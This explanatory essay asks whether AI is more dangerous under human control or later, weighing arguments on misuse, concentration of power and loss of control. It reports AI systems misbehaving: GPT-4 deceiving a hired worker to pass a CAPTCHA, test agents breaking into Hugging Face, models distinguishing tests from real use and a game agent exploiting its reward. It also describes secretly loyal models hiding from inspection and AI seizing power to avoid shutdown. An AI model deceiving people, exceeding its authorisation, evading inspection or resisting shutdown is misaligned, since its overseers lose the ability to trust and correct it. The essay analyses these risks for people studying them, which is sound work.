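# Is AI more dangerous now, while people control it, or later? Arguments and evidence on the timing of risk

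## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines and software that perform tasks which normally take human intelligence, such as writing text or recognising a face. People who study the harm it could do disagree about when the danger is greatest. Some hold that AI is most dangerous now, while people control it, because criminals, states and companies can already use it to hurt others or gain power over them. One example would be someone using an AI model to help design a new virus. Others hold that most of the danger will come later, when systems become so capable that nobody can stop them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from an American policy institute, retells a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a system far cleverer than any person has the goal of making paper clips. The system takes resources from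 every other activity to make them and fights the people who try to switch it off.

The contrast is more than a decade old. In the 2014 essay *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on whether anyone can. Seth Baum (2016) described a field in two camps. One wanted action against superintelligent machines even if they were centuries away. The other thought the subject premature, and Baum cited Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who had called it a distraction from the problems AI was already causing. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, drew much the same line as Hawking in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He said that in the short term people are "still in charge"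 but misuse AI, and that in the longer term AI may take over. Hinton takes both dangers seriously, as Hawking did, and for people like them the open question is which comes first and how large each one is.

### The terms

Narrow AI performs well in one domain or a few, as a chess program does. General-purpose AI handles many kinds of tasks without being rebuilt for each. The usual example is the large language models behind chatbots, which learn from huge quantities of text. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

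Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Concentration of power means that a few people, a company or a state gain control over others that nobody can check any longer. It overlaps with misuse but does not require it, since a company could use AI to dominate an economy lawfully and without intending harm.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The Brookings commentary gives a harmless example in which developers trained an agent to collect points in a racing game, expecting it to win races, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead. The developers still had control of the agent because they could switch it off. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct the systems. *International AI Safety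 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control", so a fault that engineers can quickly repair does not count. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the term more broadly, arguing that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts their affairs badly enough.

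A catastrophe is harm on a vast scale from which humanity could still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The choice between these thresholds can determine the answer regardless of the evidence. Someone who counts only existential catastrophes and someone who counts every large fraud may agree on all the facts about a decade and still disagree about how dangerous it was.

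### Who causes the harm, and when

Hawking's sentence and Hinton's interview both link human wrongdoing to the near future and machine takeover to the distant future. This combines two separate questions, whether a person or the AI causes the harm and whether the harm comes from existing systems or more capable later ones. A person or an AI can cause harm in either period.

People use existing AI systems to do harm every day. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who did not consent, and report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations.

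People could also do harm with systems much stronger than today's, a case that the contrast between misuse now and takeover later leaves out. Tara Deschamps, in *Surveillance risks posed by AI among the technology’s most urgent problems*, reported Hinton's worry that AI will be very good at surveillance and could help authoritarian regimes stay in power. In the extreme case, a small group that nobody elected would own a superintelligence that obeys them perfectly. Better methods of keeping AI obedient would not prevent this and might make it easier.

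Existing AI systems already act in ways that nobody intended. The Brookings commentary recalls a test in which researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to get past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites) by hiring a human. The model told the worker it was a person with impaired vision. In a far more serious case in July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither event was a catastrophe, but both show that AI can take unauthorised action without being superintelligent.

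Bostrom's paper clip example illustrates the last combination, harm that more capable systems cause against everyone's wishes. Hinton returned to it in his Nobel *Banquet speech* (2024), saying that we have "no idea whether we can stay in control" of beings more intelligent than ourselves.

Some cases are borderline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, in which case a human decision would start the harm and the AI would continue it. It adds that AI systems might gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, with no single person or machine to blame. Some items on Hinton's short-term list are not misuse. Job losses, a widening gap between rich and poor, and models that repeat the racial bias in old parole decisions can all occur without anyone intending harm.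 "While people control it" therefore covers more than crime. An argument that people are the main cause of harm from AI does not, by itself, show that the harm comes early.

### What "more dangerous" can mean

The claim that AI is more dangerous now can mean at least three things, and writers often shift between them. It may mean that the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per year given that none has yet happened, is higher now than it will be in a typical later year. It may mean that the present period accounts for the larger share of all the risk there will ever be. Or it may mean that present dangers are a better target for today's efforts than later ones.

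A period can have a higher risk per year and still account for less of the total risk. To take invented figures, suppose that people stay in control for ten more years, with a one in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, and that the chance is one in 300 each year for the century after that. Each of the first ten years is then three times as dangerous as a later year. But the chance that catastrophe comes in those ten years is about 10%, and the chance that it comes in the following century is about 26%, because the century is longer.

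A period can carry more total risk than a later one even if each of its years is less dangerous. Suppose that people control AI for fifty years, with a one in 200 chance of catastrophe each year. Humanity then hands over control to superintelligence in a single year, with a one in ten chance of catastrophe, after which the risk vanishes. The handover year is twenty times as dangerous as any year before it. But the total chance of catastrophe is about 22% over the fifty years and only about 8% in the handover year, allowing for the chance that catastrophe has already happened. A person who says "the danger is now" could therefore be right about the yearly risk and wrong about the total, or vice versa.

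Where to put effort is a separate question, because it also depends on which risks effort can reduce. A modest risk that a law or a software patch would remove may deserve more work today than a larger one that nobody yet knows how to reduce. The Brookings commentary makes roughly this argument. It accepts that highly capable systems could pose extreme risks and that developers will eventually have to deal with them, but it asks policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms. Later evidence has weakened part of its case, which relied on signs in mid-2025 that AI progress had slowed. Seven months later, Bengio and colleagues found continued improvement in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation.

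Hinton's answer depends on how the question is read. Deschamps quotes him calling the existential threat the one he has talked about most, "but that's not the most urgent part". Work on a later danger can still need to start early if it takes a long time. In the banquet speech, Hinton said that research on keeping control is urgently needed, though he places that danger further off.

Baum doubts that anyone has to choose between addressing present and future dangers. He gives the example of research on unwanted side effects, which might stop a military drone from killing civilians along with its targets, and might one day stop a superintelligence built for the stock market from attacking people. He also argues that governments are badly placed to deal with either problem because they have weak links with AI developers. When the same work helps with both dangers, ranking them matters less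 for deciding what to do. But people still have to choose when the remedies differ and money and attention are scarce, and that choice raises the moral question of how to weigh people who suffer today against people who may suffer later.

Some forecasts don't fit neatly into any of these readings. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* reports that Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, expects 12 to 15 bad years from 2027, caused by human failings that AI magnifies rather than by AI taking control. In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *Our Guest Mo Gawdat Discusses*, he blames an arms race that serves a few people, and expects "total abundance" afterwards. He clearly expects the worst to come early. But a dystopia is a condition people live through, so his prediction can't be converted into a yearly chance of catastrophe without assumptions about how bad it gets.

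### How narrow, and how controlled, AI is in 2026

The leading AI systems in 2026 are general-purpose, and they increasingly work as agents. One model can draft a contract, write software and then run the software. People who argue that AI is more dangerous now often describe it as a narrow tool that people control, which is only partly true of these systems.

Writers use "narrow" in different ways, which causes confusion. The Brookings commentary treats language models as narrow because they fall short of general human intelligence. Bengio and colleagues use the word for systems that do one task or a few very similar ones, so they count the same models as general-purpose. They also classify AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to many tasks. All of those tasks are within biology, though, so AlphaFold 3 is narrow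 when judged by the range of domains it covers.

Biological tools of this kind are the main reason to consider narrow AI. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an ill-intentioned expert could develop a new bioweapon with a model that is strong in biology and mediocre at everything else. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on Bengio and colleagues' findings, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential. That figure does not measure how much such a tool would help an attacker who still needs materials and a laboratory.

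Transformer concedes that loss of control, unlike the danger from bioweapons, depends on general AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites Aguirre (2025), who locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Today's leading systems have made some progress on all three, so part of what the second camp fears is already here.

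"Human-controlled" also needs qualifying. Here it describes the period in which AI mostly does what some person tells it to do, and people can correct it or switch it off. By that standard the period has not ended. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated the judgement in August 2026, but it cites the earlier review and so adds little independent support. Control is still looser than the phrase suggests. Bengio and colleagues note that agents leave people less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. They also note that models more often tell a test from real use, so a developer may approve a system without having seen its worst behaviour.

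### What evidence can settle

In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find out what people who argue about AI disagree on. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a long-running technology podcast into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists.

On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements (those that would remain if the others were resolved) were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values, although current facts made up 39% of the premises. The sample is one podcast's guests, and the split between optimists and pessimists is not the same as the split over timing. Still, the result suggests that better data about the present will settle only part of the dispute.

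Conceptual argument can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, for instance whether a more intelligent system would have reason to resist correction, but it cannot supply a probability. Formal models calculate what assumed probabilities imply over decades, as in the simple example with invented figures above, and their results are only as good as those assumptions. Surveys and forecasts address the later years directly, but nobody can score most of them until those years arrive.

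Experiments can measure uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with other resources such as the internet. They can also show whether AI agents take unauthorised actions in tests. It is hard to know whether these results will hold outside the laboratory or for models stronger than today's.

Records of real events avoid the first of those problems, but the second affects them badly. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some harms that are already happening, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Both camps should therefore expect the record in 2026 to show many crimes committed with AI and few cases of AI escaping human control, so these counts cannot show which camp is right. Trends would be better evidence. If failures of control grew more serious as systems became more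 capable, while safeguards kept the damage from misuse steady, that would support the view that the greater danger comes later, and the opposite pattern would count against it.

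## The argument that misuse by people comes first

On 30 May 2023, leading AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They argued that whatever harm people fear from a rogue AI "will be far more likely at a much earlier stage" from a "rogue human" with AI's help. Their reasoning supports the claim that the harm can come earlier this way much better than the claim that it is more likely to.

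### The premises

The first premise is that people who want to do terrible harm already exist. Nobody has to explain how an AI system might come to have dangerous goals, because a person can supply them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a poisonous liquid in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. The attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The cult wanted to kill everybody but lacked the means, and the worry is that AI will give the next such group the means. Hendrycks and colleagues add that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause a disaster.

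The second premise is that a system needs less capability to help a person do harm than to do it alone. For example, an attack with a new virus involves designing the virus, buying materials, doing the laboratory work and releasing the result without getting caught. A person who can do most of this needs AI only for the rest, whereas an AI acting alone would have to do all of it, including the steps that require physical work and money, while its developers tried to stop it. A system that could carry out the whole attack alone could also do so at a person's request. So AI should enable a person to cause a given harm no later than it could cause that harm by itself, and probably much earlier.

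The argument that misuse comes first only works if somebody wants the harm. Many people want money and some want to kill their enemies, but very few want humanity to die out. A rogue AI, like the one in Bostrom's paper clip example, could cause extinction as a side effect of pursuing another goal, without anyone wanting it. The argument is therefore weakest for the largest harms. Lazar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting negligent and reckless use of AI as well as malicious use. But a reckless release that ends in loss of control is a borderline case that doesn't clearly support either side.

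To misuse a system, a person also needs access to it. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or keep it inside the company, but neither step necessarily restrains a model that acts against its developers' wishes. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes how some 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face during a test, without any criminal asking them to. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyber operations by then, so in hacking generally, misuse came first, as the argument predicts. For any particular model, though, unauthorised action by the model can come before misuse, because developers test it before outsiders can use it.

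Lazar and colleagues also presented the statement's signatories with a dilemma. If they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. If they thought runaway AI was some way off and required an unforeseeable scientific advance, as Lazar and colleagues suspected most did, they should put harms already under way first. A long delay was easier to assume in 2023 than it is now. The Nation reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people in the industry earnestly believe AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade. His testimony doesn't show that they are right, but it means that anyone making the argument can no longer take a long delay for granted.

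### Why narrow skill may be enough

A person who is already competent in most respects needs help only with what they can't do, so an AI system that is good at one dangerous thing may be enough for misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a system built to design harmless drugs and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that may be deadlier. The system could do nothing else of note. It produced only designs, so someone would still have had to make and spread the chemicals.

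Transformer gives a reason to expect narrow dangers to come first. AI progress has been uneven, with systems better than any human at some tasks and much worse at others. If that continues, the first large-scale harm should come from one of these uneven systems. Such a system would need a person to direct it, which fits the rogue human argument.

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts possible disasters by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the harm. It counts only disasters that would end civilisation or the human species. In this scheme, narrow AI does not improve itself. Young AI can improve itself and is more capable than most humans, but it is not yet superintelligent, and people might still switch it off. Mature AI has already taken over the world. The table below gives some of the paper's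 examples.

| Level of AI | People cause the harm | AI serves malevolent people | AI pursues goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Dangerous biotechnology, swarms of killer drones, a wrong command to a robot army | No example | No example |
| Young | No example | A doomsday weapon for blackmailing the world | AI kills humans in order to dominate the world |
| Mature | No example | "Evil AI" | Paper clip maximiser |

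Human causes dominate the first row of the table, and AI's own goals appear only in later rows, as we would expect from the rogue human argument. But Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI failures to become more likely and more serious over time, and to peak later, between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power. Malevolent people also appear at every level of the table, with better weapons each time.

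Their main example of a narrow danger is a computer virus with some AI built in. It could adapt to many kinds of hardware, search for security holes and write emails that persuade people to install it. That was speculation in 2018, but language models can now do parts of it. Rescorla (2026) judges that existing models can mount sophisticated cyber attacks, in a working draft from July titled *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. These models don't fit neatly into the 2018 scheme, because they handle far more than one domain but do not yet improve themselves without people.

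Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that a virus of this kind would cause extinction if it affected only one domain, such as cars or power stations. Extinction would take many viruses at once, or one that could infect almost every computer and was designed to do as much damage as possible. So narrow skill may be enough for a catastrophe, but an existential one would probably also need unusually wide reach.

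Biology is often proposed as an exception. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as intentional harms caused by people, with a direct path from a capable model to mass casualties. A direct path makes the danger easier to imagine and probably means it would arrive sooner. Chin also noted in September 2025 that nobody had credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting new ways to make a bioweapon. Experiments can test how much the models help with known methods.

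### Unreliable systems with wide access

The argument so far has been about AI that does what a malicious person wants. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), Gary Marcus was more worried about what he called "Mediocre AI", unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that have growing access to other software and to the world. In his view, access matters more than intelligence, because a fool with nuclear launch codes is more dangerous than a genius without them. Marcus expected criminals and terrorists to exploit these systems too, but an unreliable system can also do damage without any criminal, when somebody trusts it with a job it can't do.

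Marcus has since applied the point to war in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that governments have begun to use unreliable AI in military settings and that its mistakes could accidentally escalate a conflict, causing thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of expert views collected by WIRED, quotes a similar warning from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute that AI would make nuclear operations extremely unsafe and could cause catastrophic failures.

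Whether this danger shrinks as AI improves depends on how quickly people give it important jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that a system's failure rate halves in a year while the number of critical tasks people give it grows tenfold. Failures then rise fivefold, although the system has become more reliable. If people waited for reliability before granting access, the danger would fall over time, and Marcus's concern would apply mostly to the present.

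Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, which cites 2026 work by Rabanser and colleagues, argues that AI is still unreliable and will stay so for a long time. Marcus wrote much the same about agents in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. But after the Hugging Face attack, "mediocre" no longer seems quite the right word. An agent can be skilled enough to break into another company and still not reliably keep to its task, which is what matters most to its owner. At that point the danger Marcus described in 2023 starts to merge with loss of control. He seems to have half expected this, since he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for harder systems to come and said that the choice between near and distant risks was "not an either/or situation".

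### Gawdat's forecast and its extra premise

Mo Gawdat, the former Google executive who expects 12 to 15 dark years from 2027, goes much further than the others here, who say that people are the nearer danger. He says that people are the only danger and that AI will rescue us from them once it is clever enough.

The first half of Gawdat's forecast is a version of the misuse argument. In an August 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said that AI would magnify "the evil that men can do". Gizmodo reports that he wants governments to regulate how people use AI rather than how developers design it, just as the law punishes killing someone with a hammer but does not regulate the shape of hammers. He thinks the dark years he forecasts are avoidable in principle, but doubts that humanity is paying enough attention to avoid them.

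The second half of the forecast assumes that a superintelligence would be benevolent and that the people he blames for the dark years would give up power or lose it. Fortune (2025) reports his view that AI might replace even "evil" government leaders. According to Video Highlight's *Ex-Google Exec (WARNING): The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell*, a machine-written summary of an interview, he thinks that handing control to AI completely could be humanity's salvation. According to another machine-written summary, from Summify, he hopes for a single benevolent AI leader, which would require today's power holders to step aside.

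Gawdat is optimistic because he believes the role of intelligence in the universe is to bring order to chaos, as he told The Times in an interview that El HuffPost's *Un antiguo ejecutivo de Google X advierte sobre los próximos 15 años* reports. But order doesn't imply benevolence, since a planet that a machine had turned entirely into paper clips would also be orderly. ZDNet Korea's *전 구글 X 임원, 충격 경고…"AI, 도구 아니라 인간의 주인 될 것* quotes him from January 2026 giving a different view, that intelligence is a force without polarity, which does wonderful things in a good cause and pure evil in a bad one. If so, a superintelligence would be good only if somebody had given it good goals. The people best placed to do that would be the ones running AI during the dark years, whom Gawdat doesn't trust.

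Live Science's opinion piece *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* gives a different reason to expect restraint. AI depends on electricity, chips, cooling and technicians, so a superintelligence might see that destroying humanity would also destroy what keeps it running. The author admits to speculating, and this reason for restraint would last only as long as the AI's dependence did.

Even a benevolent AI might be dangerous while it is gaining power. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a young AI would be under great time pressure, because its owners might switch it off and rival AIs might overtake it. A benevolent AI and a paper clip maximiser would then behave in almost the same way, since both would first need power to achieve anything later. The benevolent one might choose a less harmful route, but only if that did not endanger its final success.

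Turchin and Denkenberger offer a more defensible version of Gawdat's hope. They think that superintelligence is our best chance of controlling mature biotechnology, and that delaying it for decades would leave thousands of potential attackers with dangerous tools and nobody able to stop them. But this would work only if developers built a superintelligence whose goals include protecting people. Gawdat's forecast therefore depends on solving misalignment, which he treats as a secondary problem. Without a solution, his reasons to fear the next 15 years don't show that the years after them will be safer.

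### From "earlier" to "greater"

If both premises of the rogue human argument are true, then for any given disaster there is a range of capability in which a person could cause it with AI's help but AI could not cause it alone. Within that range, misuse accounts for all the risk. Above it, both dangers exist, and the argument doesn't establish which is larger. It also doesn't establish how long AI will stay within the range. If capabilities rise quickly, the period in which misuse is the only danger could be very short.

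People will still be able to misuse AI when it is far more capable, for as long as it obeys them, and they will be able to do worse things with it. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* points out that over the past century countries developed international law and diplomatic norms that limit the use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If AI lets people develop new weapons of mass destruction more quickly, those laws and norms may not keep up. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the AI virus they describe would do more damage the later it came, because there would be more robots, cars and power stations for it to attack.

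The main weakness in using this argument to show that AI is most dangerous now is that misuse becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. If "now" means 2026, a malicious person should be able to do more harm with the systems of 2035, unless defences improve faster. If "now" means the whole period of human control, the claim is more plausible, but that period could include systems much stronger than any that exist today. People who say that misuse is the greatest danger often start with crimes that are happening today, then include catastrophes that would need much better AI.

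### Attack and defence

Whether misuse gets worse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The Mediafax summary reports computer scientist Sayash Kapoor's view that AI could give attackers a temporary advantage in computer security over the next few years. Automated tools find security holes quickly, while defenders need time to adapt. If he is right, the risk from cyber attacks should rise and then fall as defenders use the same tools to find and repair the holes. This is some of the best support for the view that AI is more dangerous now, because it gives a reason for the risk to decline later even though AI keeps improving.

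Turchin and Denkenberger agree that speed matters. If AI viruses appear gradually, antivirus companies can prepare, and people can turn off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough or a coordinated surprise attack would leave no time for either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends this kind of preparation, with resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. It warns that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies.

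Biological attacks look harder to defend against than attacks on software. A software fix can reach millions of computers quickly, but a vaccine takes time to develop, make and deliver, and people have to agree to take it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. They conclude that the attacker has the advantage, since one release could spread around the world before anyone mounted an effective defence.

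They also expect the number of possible attackers to grow. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and the cost of gene synthesis, which produces custom genetic material, has been halving about every 15 months. In their view, the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people who could make one, so if AI raised that number from 30,000 to three million, the risk would rise a hundredfold.

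That rule is probably too simple. It assumes that the newcomers would be as likely as today's experts to attempt an attack and to succeed, and nobody knows whether either is true. Access to materials might also limit attackers more than knowledge does. But if the rule is even roughly right, biological misuse will grow more dangerous as AI improves. Kapoor expects the opposite for computer security after the first few years, so the two kinds of misuse should be forecast separately.

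### Disasters that leave survivors

Most disasters that people could cause with AI would leave survivors who could respond. After a ruinous cyber attack or even a chemical attack on a city, governments could arrest the people responsible, restrict the models they used and repair the weaknesses they exploited. Each disaster would then lower the risk of the next one. Loss of control is different, at least under the strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use, because people would have no clear path to regaining control. Misuse disasters can therefore happen first and more often but still account for less of the risk of permanent ruin.

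People who put misuse first reply that a few misuse disasters might not leave enough people to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an engineered pandemic could be an existential threat. They estimate that the Black Death killed 200 million people, equivalent to four billion today, and they expect that someone could design a pathogen that is deadlier or spreads more easily than any natural one. 80,000 Hours is also more worried about bioweapons than about any other new means of destruction.

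A plague on the scale of the Black Death would still leave about half of humanity alive. That would be worse than any event in history, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never rebuild. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a worse case, in which an attacker uses narrow AI to design many viruses and releases them together, so that people who survive one disease may die of another. Extinction through misuse is therefore conceivable, though not necessarily likely, and humanity might not always be able to recover from misuse.

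People could also cause permanent ruin by means other than disease. If a dictator used AI to make rebellion impossible, almost everyone might survive but be unable to respond.

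## The argument about concentration of power

Dictators have always needed other people's help. Police have to arrest their opponents, officials have to collect taxes, and workers have to keep the power stations running. Any of these people can refuse, leak documents or change sides. In August 1991, for example, a coup by hardliners against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the parliament building in Moscow. AI that could do all these jobs and obeyed only the people in charge would remove this check.

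In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives the example of AI systems that do the work of a tax agency and would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its political opponents. Barak adds that the laws restraining governments do not account for AI that can identify anonymous people or make huge numbers of important decisions automatically. The worry is that somebody would use this opportunity to take power, though people could also lose their leverage gradually, without anyone planning it.

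### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the Oxford research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could allow one person or a small group to seize power, even in an established democracy.

A head of state or military commander could concentrate power most directly by replacing people with AI that is loyal only to that leader. The AI would have to do the jobs of soldiers and officials well enough that the leader no longer needed them. Replacing soldiers would require robots and drones that can hold a city without human crews. A leader who already has lawful command could do much of this openly, presenting it as a way to save money or keep up with a rival country, and perhaps nobody would object until the AI received its first illegal order.

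The head of an AI company has no army, but could train models to serve customers normally while staying secretly loyal to one person, then sell them to governments and armed forces. The models would have to hide this loyalty from every inspection and recognise the right moment to act. Models can already tell some tests from real use, which is part of what hiding a loyalty would require. If AI later does most of the work of building its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, so the plotter might need to insert it only once.

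A few people could also gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. The danger comes from their lead over everyone else, because the same AI would also help defenders if it were widely available. One project could gain such a lead by automating its own research. The people controlling the project would then use their advantage to gain more power until they could stage a coup.

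These routes can be combined. For instance, a company with exclusive access to the best models might help a president replace officials with AI systems that are secretly loyal to the company.

### When the danger would be greatest

AI can already help a ruler watch and censor people, since that mostly means sorting through large amounts of text, images and video. It reduces the number of people needed to read messages, but people still have to make arrests. Replacing the police, the army and the civil service would take much more capable AI, which would also have to obey the ruler. The danger of an AI-enabled coup should therefore be greatest after AI can replace enough of a state's workforce and before people lose control of AI, if they ever do.

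Nobody knows how long that period would last, or whether it would happen. AI might escape human control inside computer networks before anyone has built robots that can police a city. In that case a ruler could never replace the army with obedient machines, although a group with exclusive access to hacking or persuasion tools might still have had time to use them.

Better alignment could lengthen the period in which capable AI obeys people. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a successful coup is 1% a year during that period. If people lose control after five years, the total chance of a coup before then is about 5%. If better alignment keeps AI obedient for thirty years, the total rises to about 26%. The same work would reduce the risk of losing control, so it could make people safer overall, but it would leave them exposed to whoever gives the AI its orders.

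Some alignment work would reduce both dangers. A method for finding hidden goals in a model might also find a secret loyalty, and developers could train AI to refuse orders to break the constitution. It matters whose intentions the AI serves. The economist Gans (2026) points out in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that a human always chooses the objective that a machine learning system pursues.

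Barak doubts that a model's good character would be enough to stop a coup. A human official can go home, talk to neighbours and read the news, while a model in a classified facility has little information beyond what its users give it, so it may not detect that it is helping with a coup. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules, which will push developers towards models that refuse less. He also thinks it would be undemocratic for developers to build an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself when to leak state secrets.

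### Acemoglu's case that control by people is the problem

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argues that people worry too much about superintelligence and too little about who owns AI (*The AI safety debate is all wrong*, 2024, reprinted in the Oman Observer).

Acemoglu imagines that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, arrives at time T, perhaps in 2040. If AI starts acting on its own sooner, T is that earlier day. One year before T, AI is already highly capable, but people, whom he calls Corporation X, still control it. If Corporation X wanted to destroy democracy and enslave people, it could, and safeguards against malicious use would not stop it because it owns the system. The threat that others expect from AGI would therefore exist before AGI does.

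Corporation X might also do this damage without wanting to. Acemoglu argues that democracy may stop working properly if inequality gets too high, but a company would not stop enriching its shareholders for that reason. He concludes that aligning AGI would not make us safe, and that we need stronger institutions to restrain technology companies and governments.

That conclusion seems right, but the argument doesn't show that people are the greater danger. People are in control before T by definition, so the argument depends on AI already being powerful enough for a takeover by then. This is plausible if capabilities grow steadily and much less so if most of the progress comes in the final year. Even if AI is powerful enough by then, the danger that arrives first may not be the largest. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* made a similar objection to an earlier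 essay of his, which had argued from the harms of existing AI that people should stop worrying about superintelligence. It compared this to dismissing a future famine caused by climate change because climate change is already causing hurricanes.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also makes it harder to think of T as a single day, because the agents acted on their own in important ways, yet people could still stop them. According to Gans, Acemoglu attributes such behaviour to "distorted intelligence". Acemoglu suspects that the agents did what their training rewarded, based on measures of success that nobody could fully specify, and he expects such systems to malfunction more as people demand more from them. Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, which AI safety researchers have long feared.

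Acemoglu's forecasts suggest that the worst of the danger he describes is some way off. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that companies will profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía* adds that he thinks AI is still far from being a superhuman force. If he is right, no ruler could soon replace a state's workforce with AI. But the estimate covers only automation that is profitable for companies, and a ruler who feared a mutiny might buy machines even if they cost more than soldiers and did the job worse.

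He also told the Spanish news site elDiario.es that democratic institutions are already losing control because a handful of companies are developing AI to automate work and centralise power. This is a different sense of "loss of control", since the AI in his example does what its owners want.

### Why automation could favour repression

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when a state would respond to automation with force. The model has two groups, workers and the owners of capital (the machines), and the state acts for the owners. Machines can do any task a worker can. Workers may revolt, but a revolt succeeds only if enough of them join.

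A worker who joins gives up the wage *w* and pays a cost *c*, and gets a benefit *b* if the revolt succeeds. If *p* is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when

*p* × *b* > *w* + *c*, or equivalently *p* > (*w* + *c*) / *b*.

The benefit of a successful revolt is proportional to the income from capital per worker. Automation raises that income relative to wages, so workers will join a revolt with a lower chance of success. For example, using invented numbers, if the wage is 4, the cost of joining is 1 and the benefit is 10, a worker joins if the chance of success is above 50%. If automation cuts the wage to 2 and raises the benefit to 15, the chance only has to be above 20%.

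The state can prevent a revolt by limiting automation, but this also limits the owners' profits. It can instead tax incomes and pay for public services that workers would lose if they revolted, or it can use repression. Public services have to become more generous as automation increases, while repression costs a fixed share of output. Once there is enough capital, repression is cheaper. A state that began by sharing wealth then switches to repression, and machines eventually do every task. In a version of the model that starts with a democracy, the growth of capital leads the owners to support a coup.

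Acemoglu and colleagues find exceptions when the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. The historical cases they cite are also mixed. The Mexican state repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, but in the American coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, the authorities found new ways to compensate the workers.

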